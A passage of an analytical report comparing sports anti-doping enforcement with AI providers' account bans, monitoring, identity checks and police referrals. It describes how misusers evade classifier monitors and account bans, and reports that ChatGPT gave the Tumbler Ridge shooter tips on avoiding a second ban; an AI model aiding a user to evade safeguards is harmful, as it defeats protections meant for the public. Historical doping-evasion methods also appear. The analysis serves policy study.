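The athlete also loses the result of the competition where the positive sample was taken, and normally every later result until the suspension begins, along with the medals, points and prize money. Sports bodies can add fines only if they have already imposed the longest ban available.

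Several rules can shorten or remove a ban. Athletes who prove they were not at fault at all serve no ban, and those who prove that a contaminated product was the cause and that they were not significantly at fault can receive just a reprimand. The authorities can also suspend up to three-quarters of a ban if the athlete's information leads to a case against someone else.

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps this structure but adds more steps between the extremes. In the table, "serious drug" means a drug that is not a specified substance.

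| Situation | Until the end of 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious drug, athlete cannot disprove intent | 4 years | 4 years, or 3 if the athlete proves the source and a purpose unrelated to sport |
| Serious drug, athlete proves the source and a lack of intent | 2 years or less | 2 years or less |
| Serious drug, source unknown | 4 years, or 2 if the athlete disproves intent | 4 years, or 2 if reliable scientific evidence rules out intentional use |
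| Recreational drug taken out of competition for reasons unrelated to sport | 3 months, or 1 with treatment | 2 months for a first offence |
| Prompt admission | 1 year off bans of 4 years or more | 25% off most bans, up to 1 year |
| Help that leads to a case against somebody else | Up to 75% suspended | Up to 75% suspended |
| Other valuable information | No reduction | Up to 15% suspended |

The last row is new. WADA gives the example of an athlete who learned from the internet how to dope without being detected and has nobody else to implicate. Laboratories need descriptions of such methods, as the THG case showed, but under the 2021 Code this athlete would have had little reason to provide one.

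### When a missed test is an offence

Three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months bring a two-year ban. A panel can reduce the ban to one year if the athlete's fault was slight, but not if last-minute changes of plan suggest that the athlete was avoiding testers.

Daria Pikulik, a Polish cyclist and Olympic silver medallist, accepted an 18-month ban for three such failures, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA reports that rider Daria Pikulik has accepted an 18-month sanction*. The headline of Becket's *Olympic silver medallist has results stripped over testing no-shows* (2026) quotes her as saying that she never intended to break the rules. The authorities did not have to show that she intended to, or that she had taken a banned substance.

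Daria Pikulik's 18-month ban for missing three anti-doping tests ran from 9 December 2024 to 8 June 2026, but the agency announced it on 19 October 2026, when it could no longer keep her out of a race. The agency's rule allows a ban to be backdated when a long delay is not the athlete's fault. Pikulik lost her results from those 18 months but kept her Olympic medal (Rogers, 2026, *Polish rider Daria Pikulik receives backdated suspension for missing three anti-doping tests*). When athletes keep racing while their case is open, backdating means they lose past results instead of missing future races.

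In two other cases that month, the bans were at the low and high ends of the range. The International Testing Agency announced a 12-month ban for the Ukrainian cyclist Kyrylo Tsarenko and later a two-year ban for the Moldovan boxer Cristina Chiper.

WADA says whereabouts failures are more than "paperwork violations", because surprise tests are impossible without reliable addresses. But dopers can still avoid some tests by staying away from home, since an athlete can miss two in twelve months without a ban. Refusing a test normally brings a four-year ban. From 2027, after a third failure, panels will weigh all three equally and expect the athlete to have been on alert after the first two.

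### Lance Armstrong

The American cyclist Lance Armstrong won seven consecutive Tours de France from 1999 to 2005 and often pointed to the hundreds of drug tests he had passed. Relying mostly on testimony and documents, USADA banned him for life in 2012 and disqualified his results back to August 1998.

USADA's *Reasoned Decision* (2012) draws on 26 witnesses, 11 of them former teammates of Lance Armstrong. They described the team's use of EPO, testosterone and transfusions, and Armstrong's part in supplying them and pressing others to use them. Financial records showed that he paid more than $1 million to a company run by Michele Ferrari, an Italian doctor whom several riders identified as their doping adviser.

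The witnesses also explained how riders had passed so many tests. Riders injected small amounts of EPO into a vein so that it would clear quickly, and sometimes they did not answer the door when testers came. One teammate said that at the 1998 world championships a team doctor smuggled a bag of saline past a tester to dilute Armstrong's blood.

Laboratories did have some evidence against Armstrong. French researchers had found EPO in stored urine from the 1999 Tour, and in 2005 the newspaper *L'Équipe* linked it to him. But they had tested the urine for research, without the confirmation that a charge requires. An expert for USADA estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that his blood values at the 2009 and 2010 Tours were natural. The biological passport was already in use at the time of those Tours, yet nobody had brought a passport case against him.

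Armstrong declined a hearing, so no panel tested the witnesses' accounts. Some witnesses had a motive to cooperate, since six teammates received six-month bans instead of the two years that were standard at the time. But their accounts supported one another, and in January 2013 Armstrong admitted to doping in all seven of his Tour victories. USADA also pursued violations older than the eight-year limit then in force, arguing that he had fraudulently concealed his doping.

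In 2010, five years after the last of Lance Armstrong's seven Tour de France victories, his former teammate Floyd Landis, whose own doping ban had already ended, accused him of doping. Until then, almost everyone who knew about the doping had a career or a reputation to protect.

### How much doping do tests miss?

In 2018, 4,896 of 344,177 samples tested positive, or 1.42% (WADA, 2020). Athletics Africa puts the share at 0.77% in 2022 and 0.80% in 2023. This fall is not good evidence that doping nearly halved, because WADA has set minimum reporting levels for some common contaminants, and laboratories may now leave out traces they once reported. Not every positive is an offence, either. Bouchez and Guillou report that athletes had medical exemptions for 5 of the 16 positive samples at the Rio Games.

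In 2011, researchers working for WADA tried to measure doping by surveying 2,167 athletes at the athletics World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. The survey, reported in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018), protected each person's answer by mixing in a harmless question.

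Each athlete thought of somebody's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a banned substance or method in the past twelve months. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no", so no answer could incriminate anyone. About a third of athletes would get the birthday question, and half of those would say yes. If *d* is the share who had doped, the expected share of yes answers is

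*y* = (2/3)*d* + (1/3)(1/2),

which gives *d* = (*y* − 1/6) / (2/3). At Daegu about 46% of answers must have been yes, since the estimate was 43.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 47.9%. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%, with an interval of 52.4% to 61.8%. The University of Tübingen sets these figures beside the positive tests at the two events, which were 0.5% and 3.6%.

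The survey's confidence intervals do not account for respondents who answered carelessly or lied. If everyone had ignored the instructions and answered at random, half of the answers would have been yes, and the formula would have estimated that 50% had doped. Careless answers therefore pull the estimate towards 50%. Dopers who falsely answer no pull it down. Ulrich and colleagues thought that, on balance, they were unlikely to have overestimated doping.

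Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Hidden figures*, although Petróczi had worked on the original survey. They analysed answers collected at the same events with a second method, in which athletes saw four harmless statements and one about doping and reported only how many were true. Each harmless statement had a 50% chance of being true, so an average above two would indicate doping. They found signs that about 32% of the Daegu respondents had not followed this method's instructions.

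| Estimate | Daegu | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday survey | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting survey | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |

The two survey methods differ even on which event had more doping. Random answering alone is a poor explanation for the gap between their estimates. More than three-quarters of the Daegu athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 21.2% into an estimate of 43.6%, and random answers could not have raised the Pan-Arab estimate above 50%. Some athletes may have misunderstood one method or lied more readily in the other.

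Blood data offer a check that does not depend on athletes' honesty. Researchers compare the spread of values in a whole population with the values expected from clean and doped athletes, without deciding who is guilty. Ulrich and colleagues cite an average doping prevalence of about 14% from such work. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) estimated 18% for endurance athletes at Daegu itself. This method cannot count sprinters and throwers who used steroids, so the total for the event could be higher.

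A figure of about 20% is therefore easier to defend than 44%, but both are many times the share of positive tests. The surveys cover a whole year and a urine test may cover only a few days, so the figures allow only a rough estimate of the odds of catching a doper. If 20% of athletes dope and 0.8% of samples are positive, a doper's sample tests positive about 4% of the time. The International Testing Agency's *ITA Annual Activity Report 2024* lists more than 44,400 samples from over 17,200 athletes, or about 2.6 each. At 4% per sample, a doper who gave 2.6 samples a year would have about a 10% chance of a positive test.

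Testing can be much more extensive before a major event. About 90% of athletes at the Paris Olympics gave at least one sample before or during the Games, and authorities recorded about 40 violations in that period, according to Franceinfo's *Paris 2024 : 39% des sportifs ont été contrôlés* (2024). The 6,130 samples from the Games themselves had produced five positive cases by September 2024.

### When doping pays

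Let *G* be what an athlete gains from doping, *p* the probability of detection and *F* everything the athlete loses if caught. For someone who cares only about money, doping pays when

*G* > *pF*.

Suppose doping would earn an athlete an extra $100,000, and a clean career pays $75,000 a year. A four-year ban costs $300,000, and the athlete must also return the $100,000, so *F* is $400,000. Doping pays if the chance of detection is below 25%. At the rough 10% chance above, the expected penalty is only $40,000.

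Doubling the ban to eight years would raise the expected penalty to $70,000, which is still too little to deter doping. The longer ban would not increase the penalty for an athlete with only four years left to compete. An athlete who planned to retire in a year would lose only $175,000 under either ban, so deterrence would require a 57% chance of detection. More testing increases the deterrent for all athletes. If each sample has a 4% chance of detecting doping, about seven samples a year would bring the chance of detection to 25%, provided that testers can find the athletes. Bouchez and Guillou report that on some days in Rio, testers abandoned more than half of the planned tests in the Olympic village because they could not find the athletes.

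Retesting stored samples also raises *p*. Suppose retests catch 30% of the dopers the first tests missed. The chance of detection rises from 10% to 37%, and doping is no longer worthwhile if the penalty is immediate. But people usually care less about a loss that is years away. If this athlete discounts the future by 10% a year, a penalty after *t* years counts for 1/1.1^*t* of its full value.

| When retests catch the athlete | Expected penalty | Does doping pay? |
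|---|---|---|
| No retests | $40,000 | Yes |
| Immediately | $148,000 | No |
| After 2 years | $129,000 | No |
| After 6.8 years | $96,000 | Yes, just |
| After 6.8 years, when the athlete has retired and loses only the $100,000 | $54,000 | Yes |

The 6.8-year delay is the average for retest cases involving Olympic medals. In this example, it removes about half of the deterrent value of retesting, even for an athlete who is still competing. A retired athlete may care more about disgrace than is assumed in the last row, which would make retesting more effective. Somebody who misuses an AI model under a false name may have less to lose than either athlete, if the worst outcome is having to pay for a new account.

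The full inspection game, a standard model in the economics of enforcement, also lets the agency choose how much to test. Suppose a test costs $1,000 and always catches a doper, and catching one is worth $10,000 to the agency. If fewer than 10% of athletes dope, testing costs more than it is worth, so the agency cuts back and more athletes dope. If more than 10% dope, the agency tests everyone and doping is no longer worthwhile. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when 10% of athletes dope and the agency tests 25% of them.

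If the authorities double the penalty to $800,000, the agency tests 12.5% of athletes at the new balance, but 10% still dope. The harsher penalty saves the agency money without reducing doping. Tsebelis (1990) made the same argument about crime in general in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*. The result fails if the agency can commit to a testing rate in advance. An agency that always tested 30% of athletes, however few it caught, would make doping unprofitable throughout the example. Fixed testing programmes are closer to that agency than to one that reacts to every change, so longer bans may still reduce doping.

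Other models explain why *G* can be large even when doping makes nobody better off. In *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, Haugen (2004) considers two equally good athletes competing for one prize. If the prize is $200,000 and a doped athlete always beats a clean one, doping raises an athlete's chance of winning from 50% to 100% when the rival is clean and from 0% to 50% when the rival dopes. Doping is worth $100,000 in either case, so both athletes dope unless the expected penalty is higher. When both dope, each has the same 50% chance of winning as if both had stayed clean.

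### Evidence from athletes

Studies of athletes suggest that fear of a ban is only part of what keeps them from doping. Overbye, Knudsen and Pfister (2013), in *To dope or not to dope*, asked 645 elite Danish athletes in 40 sports what would influence a hypothetical decision to dope. Legal and social sanctions were among the strongest deterrents, along with side effects and moral objections. A low risk of being caught was among the strongest incentives. In *Why Drug Testing in Elite Sport Does Not Work*, Strelan and Boeckmann (2006) found that moral beliefs and health worries mattered more than the threat of punishment. Both studies asked about hypothetical choices, and committed dopers may be the least likely to answer such questions honestly.

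Changes in performance are harder to fake. Iljukov, Kauppi and colleagues (2020) report in *Association Between Implementation of the Athlete Biological Passport and Female Elite Runners' Performance* that Russia's best women runners became slower after the passport was introduced. This fits a decline in doping, as do the changes in cyclists' blood described earlier. But the authorities were also banning Russian runners in those years, and removing dopers from the results would slow the average even if no other athlete had been deterred.

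The 2015 Code raised the standard ban for serious drugs from two years to four, which offered a chance to study the effect of penalties separately from that of detection. However, no survey appears to have asked comparable athletes the same questions before and after the change. The evidence that detection deters doping is therefore better than the evidence that longer bans do, though neither is strong.

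### The cost to innocent athletes

Under strict liability, an athlete is responsible for any banned substance in their body, however it got there. The Scottish skier Alain Baxter lost his bronze medal from the 2002 Winter Olympics after using an American nasal inhaler that, unlike the British version, contained a banned stimulant. The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that he had not meant to dope, but he did not get the medal back.

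An athlete who cannot find the source of a banned substance is in a worse position. The Polish cyclist Aurela Nerlo tested positive for ligandrol (LGD-4033), the drug mentioned in the Rio cases. By her own account, reported in Gran Fondo Daily's *Polish cyclist Nerlo claims two-year no-intent ban* (2026), a disciplinary panel found her violation unintentional but still banned her for two years, the minimum available to it. Halep, who traced her positive test to a supplement, was banned for nine months.

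WADA will make it hard for athletes to win such cases without showing where the substance came from, a route it calls the "narrowest of corridors". The athlete will need scientific evidence, such as other samples showing that the trace was not left over from a larger dose. A clean testing history or the lack of a motive will not be enough. An athlete who really does not know what happened may have no such evidence.

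The main defence of strict liability is that guilty athletes can give the same explanation as innocent ones. In a 1995 case about the shooter Bernard Quigley, CAS warned that many intentional dopers would escape if federations had to prove intent. The rule also protects the other competitors, since a drug can help an athlete win whether or not the athlete knows about it. This is a good reason to disqualify the result but a weaker one for a long ban, which is why the Code considers fault when setting bans.

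WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* calls contamination a legitimate problem but adds that many dopers use it as an excuse. Nobody knows how many positives are innocent. If contamination caused 1 in every 10,000 samples to test positive, it would have produced about 29 of the roughly 2,300 findings in 2023. In the earlier example, a clean athlete who gave 2.6 samples a year would face an expected loss of about $80. That is too little to make doping more attractive, but each of the 29 athletes could lose four years of their career.

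WADA has reduced some of these risks. Farmers in some countries give livestock the growth promoter clenbuterol, and athletes in Mexico and China have tested positive after eating meat. WADA now uses a minimum reporting level and an investigation to separate these cases from doping. From 2027, the lighter penalties for contaminated products will also cover other sources of contamination, such as intimate contact. The change responds to cases like that of the tennis player Richard Gasquet, who tested positive for cocaine in 2009 and persuaded CAS that it had probably come from a kiss.

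Leniency is also risky, because a national agency may accept a convenient explanation from its own country's athletes. In 2021, China's anti-doping agency cleared 23 swimmers who had tested positive for a banned heart drug, blaming contamination in a hotel kitchen. Under the 2027 Code, an agency that wants to drop such a case must first notify the athletes, impose any mandatory suspension and ask an independent expert for an opinion. Authorities will also need an athlete's consent to publish a case in which they find the athlete was not at fault.

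## Account bans, identity checks and reports to police

An AI provider controls access to its own service but cannot keep anyone out of a profession, so most penalties it can impose are ways of refusing to serve a user.

### What a provider can do to a user

The mildest response is to block a single answer or send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with suspicious cyber requests to Fable 5. Other measures apply to the whole account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing content, and restricted or terminated access. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat if the user appeared fixated on violence. After several such chats, it may pause the account, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

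The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes an experimental measure called tar pitting, in which the provider slows its answers or makes them useless without telling the user. Attackers who don't know they've been caught have no reason to open a new account. But a researcher flagged by mistake might rely on the bad answers, and couldn't appeal without knowing about the measure.

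A provider can also warn other AI companies, sue the user for breach of contract or report them to the police.

### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months. The table sets the latest ones beside those that Anthropic gave for the previous period.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
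| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold. The totals include bans on accounts in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service and bans for other breaches of its terms, so they do not measure how many people misused Claude. One person or company can also hold many accounts, like the reseller that ran more than 20,000 at once.

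In both periods there was about one appeal for every 28 bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the bans in early 2026 were mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because an honest user has more reason to appeal than someone running fake accounts. The published figures do not allow a closer estimate or explain why the success rate of appeals tripled.

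Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026 and received about 2,200 appeals a day. Hearings like those in doping cases would be impossible at that scale.

OpenAI publishes less about its bans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. The European Union also requires OpenAI to report its enforcement actions there, but OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures do not show how many users lost access.

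To review a ban, an outsider would need the provider to hand over the conversations that led to it. According to the Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), social media platforms could not or would not supply the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, so the centre could not review those decisions independently.

### Why an account ban is weaker than a doping ban

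A doping ban threatens an athlete's career. In the earlier example, four years out of sport cost an athlete $300,000. Someone banned from a throwaway account might lose only a $20 subscription, which would deter almost nobody with a serious purpose, even if the provider caught every such user. A company that has built its products on a model, or an ordinary subscriber with years of saved work, has far more to lose. Bans therefore hurt established users most, who are probably among the least likely to be attackers.

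Athletes also have to compete under one identity, because a win is worth little to them if nobody knows who won. People who misuse a model gain nothing from being known and can return under another name after a ban.

A doping ban also applies in other sports, but a user banned from Claude can still use ChatGPT or run an open model that no company controls. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An open model requires no account that a company could ban. A reseller's customers use the reseller's accounts, so banning one account does them little harm if the reseller has others.

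The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Open models are evidently good enough for much of this work. A ban has more effect when the hosted model can do something open models cannot, and that advantage shrinks as open models improve.

Unlike a sports body, which can take back a medal, a provider cannot take back an answer its model has already given. Someone who already has a working attack program will still have it after the provider closes the account, so a ban can only stop work the user has not yet finished.

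### Redwood Research's case for catching users early

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that providers could prevent some of the worst misuse just by stopping users before they finish. It was written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, and it assumes that users will keep finding jailbreaks. It also assumes that amateurs trying to build a biological weapon would need hundreds or thousands of answers, so a provider would have to catch them only once.

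Redwood proposes removing hazardous biology from the main model's training data and offering it through a separate service. Users would have to submit a passport or similar document, and might pay five times the normal price to cover monitoring. Several different AI monitors would check the traffic, and human experts would read the most suspicious part. The provider would permanently ban anyone caught seeking a weapon and refer them to the FBI.

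The monitors could be quite weak. Suppose the experts can read 0.1% of questions, and that the monitors select any given weapons question with a probability of 5%. The chance of catching someone who asks *n* such questions is

1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 99.4% for 100 questions. The table adds two smaller projects, and the number of accounts an attacker would lose on average if each ban led only to a new account.

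| Questions needed | Chance of catching the attacker at least once | Average number of accounts lost if the attacker can always return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

The last column shows why the argument depends on identity checks. An attacker can still use the answers received before a ban, so without these checks they could finish a 100-question project with about six accounts.

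The experts also have to act quickly. Suppose the attacker asks 50 questions a day and the experts take one day to act on a flag. Only a flag among the first 50 questions will lead to a ban in time, which lowers the chance of stopping the attacker to 92%. If the experts take two days, the attacker will have all 100 answers before any ban. Redwood therefore suggests pausing users who have many questions awaiting review. With the same error rates, a pause after the second flag would stop about 96% of attackers before they finished, and would interrupt about 1 in 200 honest users who asked 100 questions. Redwood also suggests sending moderately suspicious questions to a weaker model, since the provider can do that for many more questions than the experts can read.

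These calculations assume that each question has an independent chance of detection. In practice, an attacker who finds wording that gets past the monitors can reuse it. If one attacker in ten had such a method, about one in ten would succeed however many questions they asked. Redwood acknowledges that its plan fails against someone who can consistently evade both the model's safeguards and the monitors. It hopes that bans and the risk of prosecution would leave attackers too few attempts to find such a method.

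The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 people each had a 99.4% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 70%. Redwood proposes shutting down the biology service or strengthening its monitoring when more than three FBI investigations are open. The plan is also much weaker if a few very good answers are enough to build a weapon, as in the first row of the table. Redwood thinks this is unlikely but calls it a possible crux.

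Cybercrime is different because the harm mostly comes from volume. Redwood guesses that the damage might stay below $100 million if criminals get answers to no more than about 100,000 queries, so the monitors could miss more. But a provider could not easily remove hacking skills from its main model or demand a passport from every user. Redwood suggests estimating the total damage and introducing identity checks if it becomes too large. It also says that none of this helps with open models, a serious limitation given the NCSC's findings.

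### Identity checks and vetted access

AI providers often know little about who their users are, which is why Anthropic could not exclude only foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026. An identity check would make it harder to come back after a ban. The attacker in the 100-question example would need six convincing identities instead of six e-mail addresses. The Frontier Model Forum warns that criminals can use stolen identities, and that checks may shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Identity checks also make a leak worse, because the thief would get verified names along with the conversations. Redwood's proposal limits these drawbacks by checking only the people who want the biology service.

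A vetted-access programme also requires users to say where they work and why they need the model. Like an athlete with a therapeutic use exemption, the user gets permission in advance for something the rules normally forbid. Suppose 1,000 honest researchers and two attackers want help with dangerous pathogens. A provider that vets and approves 900 of the researchers and refuses everyone else turns away 100 honest people, instead of the 1,000 it would turn away by refusing everyone. Those 100 may include students and independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them.

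Vetting a customer does not vet everyone the customer serves. The chikungunya request described earlier, for example, would normally have come through a platform with dozens of users. A vetted account is also attractive to thieves, because its owner is allowed to ask questions that would look suspicious from anyone else.

### Sharing bans between companies

de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, notes that a user banned by one company can move to another or use several models from the start to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives evidence that this happens, including a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. De Mello Barreto argues for a central reporting system through which developers could warn one another.

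Anthropic already shares technical indicators, such as server addresses, that can help identify an operation while it is running, but an attacker can change servers. A provider can enforce another company's ban on a person only if it can recognise that person, so sharing bans would work much better with identity checks.

Automatically enforcing other companies' bans would also spread mistakes. If five companies had done this in early 2026, the users behind Anthropic's 42,000 overturned bans could have lost access to all five services while they waited for an appeal. Sports bodies can more fairly enforce one another's bans because the athlete has had a chance to see the evidence and ask for a hearing. A shared list of banned AI users would need similar protections. For example, companies could add only cases that a person has reviewed, and remove a name when an appeal succeeds.

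### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada, and then killed herself, according to police. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's misuse detection systems, which look for signs that a user may be furthering violence, had flagged the account.

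OpenAI's vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, later said the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning", so the case fell below its threshold for a referral. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account. OpenAI has systems to stop banned users from returning, but it found this account only after police had named the shooter, according to Briefly's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

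Detection worked in June 2025, but the ban did not keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter off ChatGPT. In September 2026, after an investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones*, MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reported that the chatbot had given her tips on avoiding another ban. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) says the chatbot advised her to be clever about what she wrote.

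Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not making one, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports. A few days later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the company's current rules. Trained staff review flagged accounts, and the most serious cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI still refers a case to the police only if there is an imminent and credible risk to others, but it says its criteria are flexible because a user may not mention a target, a method and a time. When it bans someone, it also aims to ban their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones.

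These rules still require imminence, so it is unclear whether they would have led OpenAI to report the June 2025 account. Access to the evidence that might settle the question is in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the attorney general's complaint that the company would not give the province the shooter's conversations. In October, OpenAI asked a court to review an order by the province's privacy commissioner that it produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

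Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and would establish crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

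If a provider lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police, it would report more future attackers, but also many more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose it bans 2,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and four belong to people who will attack someone. If it reports all 2,000, the police will receive 500 names for every attacker. If its reviewers choose 200 to report, including the accounts of two attackers, the police will receive 100 names for each of those two but won't be told about the other two attackers.

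OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI says the referrals have helped disrupt violent plots, and it has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

One of its examples shows how a referral can harm the person reported. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators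 lacked anything in those replies that might have shown whether he was serious. But if the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life.

### Should the law require reports?

De Mello Barreto explains that US law allows a provider to tell the authorities about a user if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The law does not clearly require the provider to do so. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be imminent resembles this exception. A company that wanted to report less urgent cases might need another legal basis, such as the user's consent.

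The best-established reporting duty concerns child sexual abuse material. Providers must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they find it, but they do not have to look for it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If the government required or strongly encouraged a company to search its users' messages, a court could treat the search as the government's own. Appeals courts have upheld the reporting duty because companies remain free not to search.

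That freedom is also the duty's main weakness, because a company that must report whatever it finds may decide to look less. De Mello Barreto suggests that AI companies could move to models that run on users' own devices, or to encryption that keeps the provider from reading the text. Companies introduced customer-held logs for privacy, but these could also reduce reporting because the provider cannot read the conversations.

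Child-safety reports also suggest that a reporting duty suits evidence that can be identified without knowing the user's purpose. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC and Anthropic made 15,079. About five in six of Anthropic's came from matching files against known abuse images, which, like a laboratory test for a known steroid, does not depend on purpose. Threats are harder to identify, because a conversation about violence may be a plan, a novel or an outburst of anger. A law requiring companies to report threats would have to define them, and companies afraid of penalties would probably report too many.

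Another option is to require providers to keep records that police could obtain through legal process. The Supreme Court upheld a similar duty for banks in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and did not give the government direct access. But in 2018 the court gave stronger protection to mobile phone location data because of how much it reveals. Chatbot conversations can reveal more. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests limiting any such system to catastrophic risks, deleting the data after a fixed period, and letting users sue if someone accesses or shares their records improperly.

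Police can already ask AI companies for records. OpenAI (2026) says it gives governments user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in that period. In the first half of 2026, the number of requests for content rose to 146.

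### Would strict liability be fair?

Under strict liability, account holders would be responsible for every harmful request from their accounts, whatever its purpose and whoever sent it. The main argument for the rule in sport also applies here, because an attacker and an honest security tester can give the same explanation.

But in security research, whether something is misuse can depend on its purpose. An attack program may do no harm when a company uses it to test its own network, but strict liability would still punish the tester. Vetted access could protect researchers who apply in advance, but not those who did not expect a classifier to flag their work.

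The owner of a stolen key has a different defence, because they did not send the requests. Just as sports bodies can disqualify a result without imposing a long ban, a provider could disable a stolen key immediately. This would also protect the owner from charges run up by the thief. The provider could ban only owners who were at fault, for example because they ignored repeated warnings.

Strict liability would not resolve cases where a classifier has wrongly flagged a user. The provider would still have to show that a violation happened, and a classifier's output is only a judgement that a text is harmful, which the user may dispute. Wrongly blocking one answer does little harm. But before a provider shares a ban with other companies or calls the police, someone should at least have read the conversation, including the model's replies.
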